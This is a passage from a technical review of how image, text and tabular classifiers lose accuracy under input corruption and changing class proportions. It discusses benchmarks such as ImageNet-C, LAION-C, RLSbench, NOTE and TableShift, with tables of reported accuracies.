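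CLIP does much worse as a zero-shot classifier. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 25.7% on ImageNet-C, ranging from 13.0% under Gaussian noise to 55.0% under brightness changes. *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that adapting the model during testing raised accuracy by 11.6 points, to 36.1%. By contrast, *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) found that glass blur reduced the accuracy of a large CLIP model by only 9.4%, perhaps because the blur was milder.

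Multimodal language models, which answer questions about pictures, usually lose little accuracy when the pictures are damaged. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested such models on 133 combinations of type and strength of image damage. The table gives results for six of these models on MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images. Each average loss is the product of two published figures, the accuracy a model gains from seeing the image and the share of that gain it loses when the image is damaged.

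| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Average loss (points) | Worst loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 90.7 | 1.7 | 29.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.2 | 2.5 | 30.2 |
| Molmo2-8B | 88.4 | 2.1 | 33.9 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 86.6 | 2.7 | 29.4 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 86.3 | 3.5 | 30.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 85.3 | 2.8 | 32.1 |

A typical corruption lowers these models' scores by 2 or 3 points, but the worst lowers them by around 30. The largest losses come from resampling and elastic stretching, which disturb the positions of details, rather than from noise or compression. The scores aren't comparable with those on ImageNet-C, because the models choose from a few written answers and can sometimes guess from the question alone. On MMMU-Pro, a harder set of questions, Qwen3-VL-4B scored 31.5% with the images and 24.4% without them. Corruption raised its average score by about half a point, or three questions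 out of 532, probably by chance.

### Robust, or already familiar?

*Response Wide Shut?* (2025) also found vision-language models fairly robust to many common corruptions, and suggests that these are frequent in the training data. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) develop this into an objection to ImageNet-C. They searched LAION, a huge collection of images from the web, and easily found pictures with the same kinds of blur, noise and compression. ImageNet-C is therefore a large shift for a network trained only on ImageNet's mostly clean photographs, but a much smaller one for a network trained on web images. A better score may mean that the training data are more similar to the test data, rather than that the network copes better with unfamiliar images.

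Li and colleagues built a replacement, LAION-C, from six distortions that rarely occur on the web. They include mosaics of tiny unrelated photographs, pictures redrawn as bent vertical lines, and images covered with stickers or geometric shapes. Each distortion has five intensities. The task has 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, so random guessing is right 6.25% of the time.

Modern networks can still lose a lot of accuracy when images are corrupted in ways that were rare in their training data. One large vision transformer's accuracy fell from 99.8% on the clean 16-class images to 57.2% on LAION-C. The best model in the main comparison scored 67.5% on LAION-C, and a ResNet-50 scored 19.9%. Two multimodal models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 54.1% and 50.2%.

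### Does a corrupted image keep its label?

ImageNet-C keeps each image's original label, even though Hendrycks and Dietterich describe the damage as ranging from "negligible to pulverizing". *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out the highest severity because it often hides the labeled object. If nobody could still identify the object, p(y|x) has changed, and a wrong answer is not necessarily due to a flaw in the network.

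If people can classify a distorted image and a network can't, the image must still contain the necessary information, so the error is a failure of the network. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) collected 82,880 human answers to images with 12 kinds of distortion. People saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 classes. They did about as well as three standard networks on greyscale images and images with reversed colours, and better on the other distortions, by a wide margin for blur and uniform noise.

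Human failure is only weak evidence that a distortion has removed the information needed to classify an image. Geirhos and colleagues trained a network on one distortion, and it beat people on that distortion by a wide margin, so the images held information that people could not use. Li and colleagues ran the same kind of check on LAION-C by fine-tuning the large vision transformer on other photographs with the same distortions. They also tested 19 people, who saw each image for 2.5 seconds.

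| Distortion | Average person (%) | Network before fine-tuning (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Vertical lines | 43.6 | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Glitches | 71.0 | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1 | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3 | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 24.6 | 67.4 |

On average, fine-tuning raised the network's accuracy from 57% to 88%. Of the 42 points the network had lost to the distortions, it lost at least 30 because it failed to use information that was still in the inputs. Missing information explains at most the other 12, since better training might recover some of them. The gains differed more between distortions at the highest intensity, where fine-tuning raised accuracy from 19% to 90% on vertical lines but only from 15% to 48% on mosaics.

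Li and colleagues call their distortions covariate shift in the strict sense, which is reasonable for the mild ones. But they chose the highest intensities so that either people or a standard network would do no better than guessing. Where even the fine-tuned network is wrong half the time, the distorted image may no longer be enough to determine the class.

These comparisons also use broad classes, whereas ImageNet has 1,000 narrow ones, including over a hundred breeds of dog. A blurred photograph may clearly show a dog but not its breed, so the same blur can preserve the label in one task and destroy it in the other. Good human accuracy on 16 classes therefore does not show that the corruptions in ImageNet-C preserve its labels.

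When a question is about an image, a seemingly harmless change to the image can change the correct answer. Saxena and colleagues found that inverting the colours lowered models' scores on MMBench by 10.1 points, and turning images upside down lowered them by 10.3. If a question asks what colour a car is, or which object is on top, the original answer is now wrong, but the benchmark still scores it as correct. Part of the drop may therefore be due to concept shift.

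### Training on noisy images

Geirhos and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on distorted images and tested them on other distortions. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, while uniform noise changes every pixel by a random amount within fixed limits. The two look much alike to people, but a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise did no better than guessing on uniform noise.

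Training on more kinds of distortion did not prepare a network for kinds left out of training. A single network trained on eight kinds did well on all of them but scored only 11% to 14% on a type of noise that was not among them. A network trained on that noise scored over 70%.

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) reached a more encouraging result in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 with Gaussian noise added to half the images in each batch. They also tuned the noise's standard deviation, and the best single value was 0.5 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The last column of the table leaves out ImageNet-C's three noise corruptions because they resemble the training noise.

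| Training | Clean (%) | ImageNet-C (%) | Without noise types (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 39.2 | 42.3 |
| Gaussian noise of 0.5 | 75.9 | 49.4 | 47.1 |
| Gaussian noise at ImageNet-C's own five levels | 76.1 | 49.2 | 45.2 |
| AugMix (mixtures of other image changes) | 77.5 | 48.3 | 50.4 |

Training with noise of 0.5 raised accuracy by almost 5 points on blur, weather and digital corruptions, none of which were in the training data. Training with the benchmark's own noise levels raised it less. Rusak and colleagues attribute the difference between their results and those of Geirhos and colleagues to the strength of the noise in the earlier study. Geirhos and colleagues also reduced the contrast of each picture to 30% before adding noise, which left less of the original to learn from. Unlike Geirhos and colleagues, Rusak and colleagues started from a network already trained on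 clean images.

The two studies help explain why the networks that Khorasani and colleagues trained on noisy images failed on clean ones. In that experiment, pixel values ran from −1 to 1, and noise of 0.15 lowered accuracy by over 20 points. On the same scale, the noise Rusak and colleagues used would be 1.0, nearly seven times as strong, yet it lowered clean accuracy by only 0.2 points. Strong noise in training is therefore not enough to cause the collapse. The most likely cause is that Khorasani and colleagues added noise to every training image, though their small training set may also have contributed. It had only 4,000 images, far fewer than ImageNet.

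The failure to generalise from one noise to another suggests that networks learn features specific to the noise they train on. Clean photographs may therefore be unfamiliar to them too. But the experiments do not rule out a problem with the batch-normalisation averages. Mixing clean images into each batch would help with either problem, because it changes both the features and the averages. A developer with noisy training data should include some clean images if the classifier must handle them.

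### Uneven damage across classes

Hendrycks and Dietterich and Li and colleagues break their main results down by corruption rather than by class, so their tables do not show whether some classes suffer more than others. Geirhos and colleagues did look at this, by measuring how evenly each network spread its answers. If a(y) is the share of answers that name class y, the entropy of the answers is

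H = −Σ a(y) log₂ a(y)

With 16 equally common classes, the entropy of a classifier's answers is 4 bits if it is perfect and 0 if it always gives the same answer. As the images got worse, people kept using all the classes about equally, while the networks increasingly favoured a few.

Under strong uniform noise, the network ResNet-152 classified almost every image as "bottle". Under phase noise, which scrambles the positions of an image's light and dark patterns, it tended to predict "dog" and "bird". These biases change with the distortion, so the class proportions in the training data do not fully explain them. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026) uses the same human trials to study which classes people and networks mistake for which.

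One possible reason is that corruption makes a network's features for different classes more similar. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Bao and colleagues found that CLIP's features vary less, both within and between classes, as corruption becomes more severe. When the features of all classes lie close together, a slight bias toward one class could determine many predictions.

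This looks like label shift to anyone who sees only the predictions. Suppose a network answers "bottle" for 90% of images and spreads the rest evenly over the other 15 classes, so that its predictions have an entropy of 0.86 bits. Bottles still make up 6.25% of the images, but judging by the predictions, they make up 90%. A method that estimates the new class shares by assuming that p(x|y) is fixed, such as Lipton and colleagues' method, would make the same mistake. Correcting for its estimate would then push even more images towards "bottle".

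When noise harms some classes more than others, the measured drop in accuracy also depends on the class proportions. A network that answers "bottle" for every noisy image scores 6.25% when the 16 classes are equally common, but 80% when bottles make up 80% of the test images, even though its recall for each class is the same in both cases.

### No common unit for severity and class proportions

A severity level is a setting in a program, such as the width of a blur. It does not measure the size of a shift, so levels cannot be compared across corruptions. Saxena and colleagues found that the mildest glass blur lowered multimodal models' performance by 8.1 points on average, while the strongest darkening lowered it by 1.6. Stronger glass blur even did less damage than the mildest version.

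No rule converts a corruption level into an equivalent change in class proportions, so the choice of settings can determine which shift looks worse. ResNet-50 lost an average of 37 points of accuracy on ImageNet-C, and the network that Cui and colleagues trained on long-tailed CIFAR-100 lost 33 at an imbalance ratio of 100, which makes corruption seem slightly more harmful. But ResNet-50 lost only 8 points under brightness corruption, which makes imbalance seem far worse. Neither comparison is fair, because the networks, the images and the sizes of the shifts all differ.

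KL divergence would measure both kinds of shift in the same unit, but its value for ImageNet-C is unknown. The rough estimate for the flow's images suggests that even faint pixel noise could far exceed 6.9 nats, the largest KL divergence that label shift can produce from 1,000 equally common classes. Li and colleagues instead measured the Fréchet distance between image features, which was about 70 between LAION and LAION-C and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. This distance compares only the inputs, so it would reflect a change in class proportions only through its effect on p(x).

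Even with a common unit for the damage, a developer would also need to know how often each shift happens to decide which to worry about. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average accuracy over corruptions, weighted by how often each occurs in the real world. Their benchmark doesn't include these frequencies and weights all five severities of a corruption equally, so a classifier whose camera encounters light fog every week and heavy snow once a year could lose much more or much less accuracy than the benchmark average.

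## Benchmarks that vary class proportions and inputs together

A factorial experiment compares the two shifts more fairly than separate experiments do, because it tests the same classifier on every combination of class proportions and input changes. It also shows whether the two shifts make each other worse. For methods that adapt to the target data, unequal classes can turn a large gain in accuracy on corrupted images into a large drop.

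### The factorial design

The simplest benchmark of this kind has two settings for class proportions and two for inputs, which makes four test sets. In an invented example, a fixed classifier sorts images into classes A and B. Its recall on clean images is 95% for A and 85% for B, and blur lowers these to 90% and 50%.

| Invented accuracies | Clean images | Blurred images |
|---|---|---|
| 50% A, 50% B | 90% | 70% |
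| 20% A, 80% B | 87% | 58% |

Compared with the clean, balanced test set, the new proportions alone lower accuracy by 3 points and blur alone lowers it by 20. Together they lower it by 32 points, 9 more than the sum of the separate effects. This interaction arises because blur mainly lowers accuracy on B, the class that has become more common. If A had risen to 80% instead, accuracy would be 93% on clean images and 82% on blurred ones, and the interaction would raise accuracy by 9 points.

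With two classes, the interaction equals the change in A's share multiplied by the change in the gap between the recalls. Here A's share falls by 30 percentage points and the gap grows from 10 points to 40, so the interaction is −0.3 × 30, or −9 points. As with label shift alone, the recalls are enough to calculate the second row of the table. This shortcut fails if a method adapts the classifier to the target data, because the class proportions can then change the recalls.

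### RLSbench

*RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) uses a large grid of this kind to test domain adaptation methods, which use labelled source data and unlabelled target data to prepare a classifier for the target. It forms 56 pairs of source and target data from 14 existing datasets of images, text and tables. The pairs include tumour images from different hospitals, satellite images from different years, and photographs paired with sketches. In some pairs, the target is a held-out part of the source data, so changing the target's class proportions produces pure label shift.

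For each pair, they drew new target proportions from a Dirichlet distribution at four levels of severity and kept the original proportions as a fifth level. Two draws at each level gave 560 combinations, on which they trained over 30,000 models. They left the source proportions unchanged, reasoning that developers can often choose their training data but have little control over the target data.

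The Dirichlet parameter for each class is its original share multiplied by α, which is 10, 3, 1 or 0.5. Smaller values of α make the class proportions more unequal. With ten equally common classes, each share has a standard deviation of 9 percentage points at α = 10 and 24 at α = 0.5. Lipton and colleagues instead use α itself as the parameter for each class, so α = 10 gives a standard deviation of only 3 points. Values of α from different studies may therefore not be comparable.

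The 13 adaptation methods belong to three families:

- **Domain alignment** trains a network to produce features with the same distribution on source and target data, often by training it against a second network that tries to tell the two apart.
- **Self-training** uses the network's own predictions on target data, called pseudo-labels, as labels for further training.
- **Test-time adaptation** takes a trained network and adjusts a small part of it, such as its batch-normalisation layers, using unlabelled target data.

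Many of these methods beat a classifier trained only on source data when the target kept its original class proportions or those proportions changed only slightly. On images, their advantage shrank at α = 1, and at α = 0.5 their typical accuracy fell below that of the source-only classifier, except for Noisy Student, a self-training method. Drawing class proportions at random in this way barely changes a fixed classifier's average accuracy, so the adaptation methods lost their advantage mostly because they got worse.

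Earlier researchers had found this weakness in domain alignment. For example, suppose the source has two equally common classes and 80% of the target belongs to class A. If alignment succeeds completely, the features have the same distribution in both domains, so the classifier predicts A equally often in both. A classifier that is accurate on the source predicts A about half the time, so it must misclassify at least about 30% of the target. Garg and colleagues showed that the problem extends to self-training and test-time adaptation.

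### Balancing, then reweighting

Their remedy has two parts, balancing the data during training and adjusting the classifier afterwards. It works with almost any adaptation method:

1. Resample the source data so that all classes are equally common.
2. Before each epoch, predict labels for the target data and draw a sample in which the predicted classes are equally common.
3. Train for one epoch on the two balanced samples.
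4. After the last epoch, estimate the target's class shares and use Bayes' theorem to correct the classifier's probabilities for them.

Garg and colleagues report that this often raises accuracy by 2 to 10 points when the proportions shift a lot, and changes it by less than 0.5 points when they don't shift. The gains are smaller when averaged over all severities of shift. The next table gives accuracies in per cent. "BN-adapt" recomputes the batch-normalisation averages on target data, and CDANN is a domain alignment method. The source-only classifier receives only the final reweighting.

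| Images | Source only | With reweighting | BN-adapt | With both parts | CDANN | With both parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.1 | 89.4 | 89.2 | 92.9 | 90.0 | 92.5 |
| Tumours | 77.0 | 77.9 | 85.7 | 89.3 | 85.5 | 88.5 |
| Satellite | 69.0 | 70.3 | 65.5 | 65.6 | 60.8 | 55.2 |
| DomainNet (photographs to art) | 50.5 | 48.2 | 50.7 | 49.8 | 54.4 | 54.3 |
| Average of 11 image datasets | 68.9 | 69.0 | 69.7 | 70.9 | 71.4 | 72.3 |

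The remedy can also lower accuracy. Its last step estimates the class shares with methods that assume p(x|y) is fixed, which is false when a classifier trained on photographs is applied to sketches and clip art. On DomainNet, reweighting lowered the source-only classifier's accuracy by 2.3 points. On satellite images, CDANN's drop in accuracy comes from balancing, since CDANN scored 57.0% with balancing alone and 61.9% with reweighting alone. Wrong pseudo-labels may have contributed, but they can't be the whole explanation, because balancing did no harm on DomainNet, where CDANN was less accurate than on satellite images.

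No method was best everywhere. On the only text dataset, a set of toxic comments, reweighting a source-only classifier raised its accuracy from 86.8% to 89.1%, and CDANN with both corrections did no better. Some methods designed for simultaneous shifts did badly. SENTRY, for example, averaged 66.1% on images, almost 3 points below the source-only classifier.

Using labelled target data to choose when to stop training also changed accuracy, by about 2 points on images and 8 points on tabular data. These changes are as large as many of the differences between methods. Since a real user would not have target labels, a study that tunes on them can make a method look better than it would be in use.

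### How a skewed batch misleads a network

The interaction between label shift and covariate shift is clearest in test-time adaptation. Many adaptation methods replace the averages that batch-normalisation layers store during training with the mean and standard deviation of the current batch of test images. The layer subtracts this mean from each signal and divides the result by the standard deviation.

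In an invented example, one signal averages 4 for cats and 0 for dogs on clean photographs, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The network subtracts the stored mean of 2, then classifies positive values as cats and negative values as dogs. Fog adds 3 to the signal for every image. The table omits the division by the standard deviation because it doesn't change the sign.

| Mean subtracted from foggy images | Cats, average | Dogs, average | Cats misclassified | Dogs misclassified |
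|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored mean, 2 | +5 | +1 | 0% | 84% |
| Batch with 50% cats, 5 | +2 | −2 | 2% | 2% |
| Batch with 90% cats, 6.6 | +0.4 | −3.6 | 34% | 0% |
| Batch with only cats, 7 | 0 | – | 50% | – |

Recomputing the mean from a balanced batch completely removes the effect of the fog. In a batch of mostly cats, the mean is high partly because of the fog and partly because cats produce a strong signal, so subtracting the mean removes both effects. The method would do the same damage to a skewed batch of clean photographs.

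Some methods also change the network's parameters. TENT adjusts the scale and offset that follow normalisation to make the predictions more confident. In *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation*, Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues (2022) explain how this fails when several batches in a row contain only one class. The quickest way to raise confidence is to move the decision boundary away from those images, which can push it past the other class. The network then mislabels images of that class when they arrive. Its confidence rises throughout, so nobody would notice the failure without labels.

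### Results on shuffled and ordered images

*NOTE* (Gong, Jeong and colleagues, 2022) measured this effect on photographs corrupted at the highest severity. The images came in batches of 64, either shuffled or grouped by class. The table gives error rates in per cent for a ResNet-18. CIFAR-10-C applies the corruptions of ImageNet-C to CIFAR-10.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C, shuffled | CIFAR-10-C, grouped | ImageNet-C, shuffled | ImageNet-C, grouped |
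|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 42.3 | 42.3 | 86.1 | 86.1 |
| Batch statistics | 21.6 | 73.4 | 76.0 | 96.9 |
| TENT | 18.8 | 76.4 | 76.0 | 96.9 |
| NOTE | 20.1 | 21.1 | 70.3 | 80.6 |

On CIFAR-10-C, recomputing the batch statistics removes about half of the errors when the images are shuffled, but adds 31 points of error when they are grouped by class. The unadapted network has the same error either way because grouping changes only the order of the images. Grouping skews the class proportions within each batch but not in the test set as a whole, so a benchmark that reports only the overall proportions would not reveal the cause of the added error.

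On CIFAR-100-C, which has a hundred classes, the error was 66.6% without adaptation. Using batch statistics lowered it to 46.6% on shuffled images but only to 65.0% on grouped ones. The damage may be smaller because each batch still contained many classes. Gong and colleagues also found that larger batches reduced the damage but slowed adaptation.

The problem also occurs outside artificially ordered data. On driving footage with simulated rain, where consecutive frames show similar objects, using batch statistics raised the error from 12.3% to 35.4%. On two sensor datasets of people's daily activities, the error rose from 62.6% to 68.6% and from 50.2% to 56.0%.

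Their own method, NOTE, reduces the dependence on the batch in two ways. It adjusts the stored averages for an image only when that image's signals differ from them by more than chance would explain. It also keeps a small memory of 64 past images, balanced by predicted class, and updates the network from those. The first part alone has an error of 24.6% on CIFAR-10-C in either order, because it processes each image separately. However, it requires a network trained with the modified layers, so it can't simply be added to an existing one.

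Boudiaf and colleagues came closer to a full factorial design. They created 12 scenarios by crossing three versions of ImageNet data, including corrupted images, with equal or very unequal class proportions and with shuffled or grouped images. When they tuned TENT for one scenario and used the same settings in the others, accuracy was up to 66 points lower than with no adaptation.

They then chose the settings that worked best on average and tested the methods in seven new scenarios. When the class proportions were unequal, none of the methods that modify the network outperformed the unmodified network. Averaged over the seven scenarios, a ResNet-50 scored 52.1% without adaptation, 49.7% with TENT and 49.3% with recomputed batch statistics. With the same settings, a ResNet-50 from another source fell from 53.4% to 28.5% under TENT, and a vision transformer fell from 67.7% to 54.0%. Vision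 transformers normally have no batch-normalisation layers, so skewed batch statistics can't be the only cause of failure.

Their alternative, LAME, leaves the network unchanged and adjusts only its output probabilities, so that images with similar features in a batch tend to receive the same label. It raised the ResNet-50's average to 55.7%. Its gains came from skewed data and averaged 6.7 points on grouped images. On shuffled, corrupted images with equal classes, it did not help and sometimes lost about half a point. Gong and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10-C, where LAME lowered the error from 42.3% to 36.2% on grouped images but raised it to 44.1% on shuffled ones.

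### Later results and partial remedies

*Adapt in the Wild* (2025) confirms that normalisation is a weak point, because skewed labels bias batch statistics towards some classes. Networks with group or layer normalisation, which compute their averages within a single image, were more stable and failed less often.

*Cross-Dataset Generalization of Bangladeshi Rice Leaf Disease Classifiers* (2026) reports that recomputing batch statistics consistently failed to help on three datasets of diseased leaves. The damage tended to increase with the difference in class proportions between source and target (rank correlation 0.62). This is consistent with the mechanism above but doesn't prove it, because datasets with different class proportions may also differ in other ways.

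*pFedBBN* (2025) proposes keeping separate averages for each predicted class and giving every class equal weight. In the fog example, the class means are 7 and 3, which average to 5 whatever the share of cats. But the method needs reasonably accurate predicted labels, and in the example the unadapted network misclassifies 84% of foggy dogs as cats. A related method, ROID, estimates each batch's class proportions from the network's average predictions. According to *In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation* (2023), ROID smooths this estimate heavily when the classes seem balanced, to avoid favouring any of them. But corruption can make a network overpredict a few classes, so even a balanced batch may look skewed.

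### Testing estimates of class proportions

Reweighting is only as good as the estimate of the new proportions. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, tested six ways of making such estimates under several kinds of shift. They used Amazon reviews of books and electronics, divided into positive and negative. The underlying classifier was logistic regression on word frequencies, so the errors of a neural network could differ in size. The six methods were:

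- **Classify and count (CC)** takes the share of reviews that the classifier labels positive.
- **Probabilistic classify and count (PCC)** averages the predicted probabilities instead.
- **The adjusted versions, ACC and PACC**, correct these figures with the classifier's error rates on source data. If the classifier labels 90% of positive and 20% of negative reviews as positive, and 55% of the target, ACC gives (0.55 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20), or 50%.
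- **DyS** finds the mixture of positive and negative source scores that best matches the target scores.
- **SLD**, the method of Saerens and colleagues, alternates between correcting the probabilities for the estimated proportions and re-estimating the proportions from the corrected probabilities.

González and colleagues created label shift by varying the share of positive reviews from 2% to 98% in training and from 0% to 100% in testing. When the two shares differed by 50 percentage points, the average error was about 17 points for CC, 16 for PCC, 9 for ACC, 4 for PACC, and 3 for both DyS and SLD.

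To test what they call global covariate shift, they varied the mixture of book and electronics reviews in both the training and test data. They crossed these mixtures with three shares of positive reviews in a factorial design. The table shows some of the results, all for classifiers trained on equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. Each figure is the average error in the estimated share of positive reviews, in percentage points.

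| Products | Positive in test data | CC | ACC | PCC | PACC | DyS | SLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same mixture | 50% | 1.4 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Same mixture | 75% | 6.8 | 1.9 | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Same mixture | 25% | 7.7 | 1.8 | 10.2 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Electronics to books | 50% | 10.7 | 14.7 | 6.5 | 10.9 | 14.2 | 20.0 |
| Electronics to books | 75% | 23.1 | 22.5 | 21.3 | 19.0 | 18.8 | 23.6 |
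| Electronics to books | 25% | 2.9 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 4.4 | 8.0 | 13.3 |

SLD is almost perfect when only the proportions change, but it is the worst method when only the products change, because it adjusts for a label shift that hasn't happened. PCC does best when only the products change, but has the largest errors when only the proportions change.

The direction of the label shift matters as much here as in the invented two-by-two example. When a classifier trained on electronics reviews is applied to book reviews, every method's error increases if the share of positive reviews rises. If that share falls, the error decreases for every method except PCC. This is probably because the classifier rates book reviews too negatively, which causes less error when fewer of them are positive. When both shifts occur and the positive share falls, CC's error is only 2.9 points, lower than with either shift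 alone. Someone who tested only this combination could conclude that CC handles both shifts well.

In a third protocol, called local covariate shift, only the number of positive book reviews changes. This change made the methods that adjust for label shift less accurate, while CC and PCC improved only because two of their errors partly cancelled. The name is misleading because covariate shift keeps p(y|x) fixed. Here p(y|x) must change, since two thirds of the book reviews are positive in training but none are at the extreme of the protocol. The protocol is better described as label shift among four groups (positive and negative reviews of each product), with two groups hidden inside each class.

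The concept-shift experiments changed the number of stars a review needs to count as positive. Every method's error grew as the training and test thresholds moved apart. None could have adapted, because the review text contains no sign that the definition of positive has changed.

### Requirements for a separating benchmark

A benchmark meant to separate the two shifts should keep the sample size the same in every cell. In the local protocol of González and colleagues, the test samples grow from about 333 reviews to 1,000 as the positive share rises from 25% to 75%, so chance errors are about 1.7 times as large at 25% as at 75%. If there are 1,000 test images per class and the most unequal cell is 80% one class, that cell can contain at most 1,250 images, so all the other cells should use 1,250 too. Training sets should also be the same size, or those with unequal classes will have less data.

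A benchmark should vary both class proportions and inputs in the training data as well as the test data. With two levels of each factor, there are four training sets and four test sets, or 16 combinations to test. The four combinations in which training and test conditions match would show how much accuracy is possible under each condition.

Results should include each class's recall for every combination of class proportions and input shift. If an adaptive method's recall for a class changes when only the proportions differ, the adaptation caused the change. The benchmark should also report the order of the test data and the class proportions within batches, because these determined whether batch statistics helped or harmed.

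The two axes also need a common measure of shift size. Garg and colleagues assume that p(x|y) changes only a little in their benchmark, but acknowledge that this is hard to verify with limited data. KL divergence could measure both shifts if the data were generated from known densities. However, KL(x|y) weights each class by its share of the target data, so if noise changes images of dogs more than images of cats, making dogs more common increases the measured input shift even with the same noise. The experimenter would have to calculate the size separately for each cell. With real photographs, testing several levels on each axis would at least show whether the ranking of the two shifts depends on the levels chosen.

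## Evidence from shifts that occurred naturally

Natural shifts usually change both the class proportions and the inputs, so they are better evidence of how much accuracy classifiers lose than of why they lose it. The largest collections are of tabular data, where each example is a row of facts such as a person's age, job and schooling. In the TableShift collection, accuracy tends to fall most where the class proportions change most. Studies of other tabular data attribute most of the loss to changes in p(y|x). The two findings are compatible because label shift usually changes p(y|x) too.

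### TableShift

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) assembled 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks from real records in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*. In each task, the source and target data come from different groups. For example, a model might learn to predict whether students will answer their next question correctly, and then be tested on students from other schools. In other tasks, the groups differ by region, race or type of health insurance.

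Gardner and colleagues compared 19 types of model, including neural networks and ensembles of decision trees. The better of two standard tree ensembles lost between 1.3 points of accuracy (predicting income) and 34.5 points (the school task, ASSISTments). Neural networks did not lose less. On the ten tasks with several source groups, a plain neural network lost 7.1 points on average, and CatBoost, the strongest tree ensemble, lost 6.8.

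Label shift, measured as the squared change in the share of positive cases, had a correlation of about 0.7 with the loss in accuracy. The measures of change in p(x) and p(y|x) showed no clear relationship with that loss. The study also reports that source accuracy and the label measure together explain 99% of the variance in target accuracy (R² = 0.993).

That last figure is probably misleading. For CatBoost, a linear fit to the published accuracies on the 15 tasks gives an R² of only 0.74, or 0.60 with source accuracy alone. The first fit uses the published shift sizes, with the values for diabetes and hypertension exchanged because they appear to be swapped. ASSISTments accounts for about three quarters of the unexplained variation. Every model lost between 34 and 38 points on that task, far more than the change in class proportions would predict.

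The usual R² compares the errors of a fit with the variation around the average. When a fit has no constant term, some software compares them with the distance from zero instead, which makes almost any fit look excellent. For the CatBoost results, this version gives 0.992, and it gives 0.989 with source accuracy alone. If Gardner and colleagues used it, the 99% is almost no evidence about class proportions. The correlation of 0.7 does not have this problem.

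### Models that always give the same answer

Part of that correlation follows from arithmetic. In the task of predicting high levels of lead in children's blood, all 12 models tested scored 97.1% on the source and 92.0% on the target. Those are the shares of negative cases in each population, so a program that always answered "no" would score the same. On a task about repaying home loans, 8 of 12 models matched the score of a constant answer. On 12 of the 15 tasks, at least one model matched that score in both populations, to a tenth of a point.

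If a classifier always predicts the same class, its accuracy depends only on the class proportions, p(y), so a change in the inputs alone can't lower it. On the lead task, the models' accuracy fell 5 points, but they were no less useful than before, since they had apparently never identified a child at risk.

More capable models need a different check. Under pure label shift, the loss in accuracy is the change in class share multiplied by the gap between the two classes' recalls. TableShift's results do not include recall, but source accuracy limits how large the gap can be. On ASSISTments, 69.5% of the source answers are correct and CatBoost's accuracy is 94.3%. The gap is largest if CatBoost misclassifies only wrong answers, in which case its recall is 100% on correct answers and 81.3% on wrong ones, a gap of 18.7 points. The share of correct answers falls by 25.8 points, so label shift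 alone can lower accuracy by at most 4.8 points.

The table applies this calculation to seven tasks. "Common class" means the class that is more common in the source data.

| Task | Common class, source (%) | Common class, target (%) | CatBoost's loss (points) | Most that label shift alone could cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments | 69.5 | 43.7 | 35.9 | 4.8 |
| Home loan repayment | 74.5 | 43.1 | 14.5 | 30.6 |
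| Public health insurance | 77.6 | 36.4 | 12.4 | 34.2 |
| College completion | 87.3 | 68.9 | 7.2 | 6.2 |
| Hypertension | 59.8 | 41.6 | 7.1 | 14.9 |
| Sepsis | 98.8 | 92.5 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Income | 67.9 | 60.2 | 1.8 | 4.0 |

ASSISTments is the only one of the 15 tasks where the loss clearly exceeds the limit, so recall and p(x|y) must both have changed, with recall falling. On the other tasks, label shift could account for all or nearly all of the loss, but so could other changes. The public insurance task, for example, separates people by disability status. Disability can qualify someone for public insurance in the United States, so two people with otherwise identical records may have very different chances of being covered. The share of people covered is then higher in one group because p(y|x) differs, where x is the rest of the record.

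### How the choice of tasks affects the result

Gardner and colleagues accepted only tasks on which well-tuned tree models had a significant gap between source and target accuracy. When the data had no obvious split, they held out one group at a time and kept the split with the largest gap. This suits a benchmark of difficult shifts, but the 15 tasks are not a representative sample of the shifts that occur in practice.

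The selection may also favour one kind of label shift. In all 15 tasks, the common class becomes rarer in the target, which lowers accuracy because most classifiers are better at recognising the common class. If the common class had become more common, accuracy would often have risen, and the task would not have been selected for a large loss in accuracy. TableShift therefore cannot show how often natural label shift is harmful.

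The weak results for the other two kinds of shift may come from how Gardner and colleagues measured them. To measure concept shift, they passed source and target inputs through a neural network and compared its internal signals. This comparison uses no target labels, so it cannot detect a change in p(y|x) when the inputs stay the same. Their measure of covariate shift ranges from 1.3 on the lead task to about 64 billion on a hospital mortality task. The two measures have a correlation of 0.99, but two intensive-care tasks with values in the tens of billions dominate it. They suggest that covariate shift may explain the remaining losses, but warn that their measures cannot establish what caused a loss.

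### Why methods for label shift did not help

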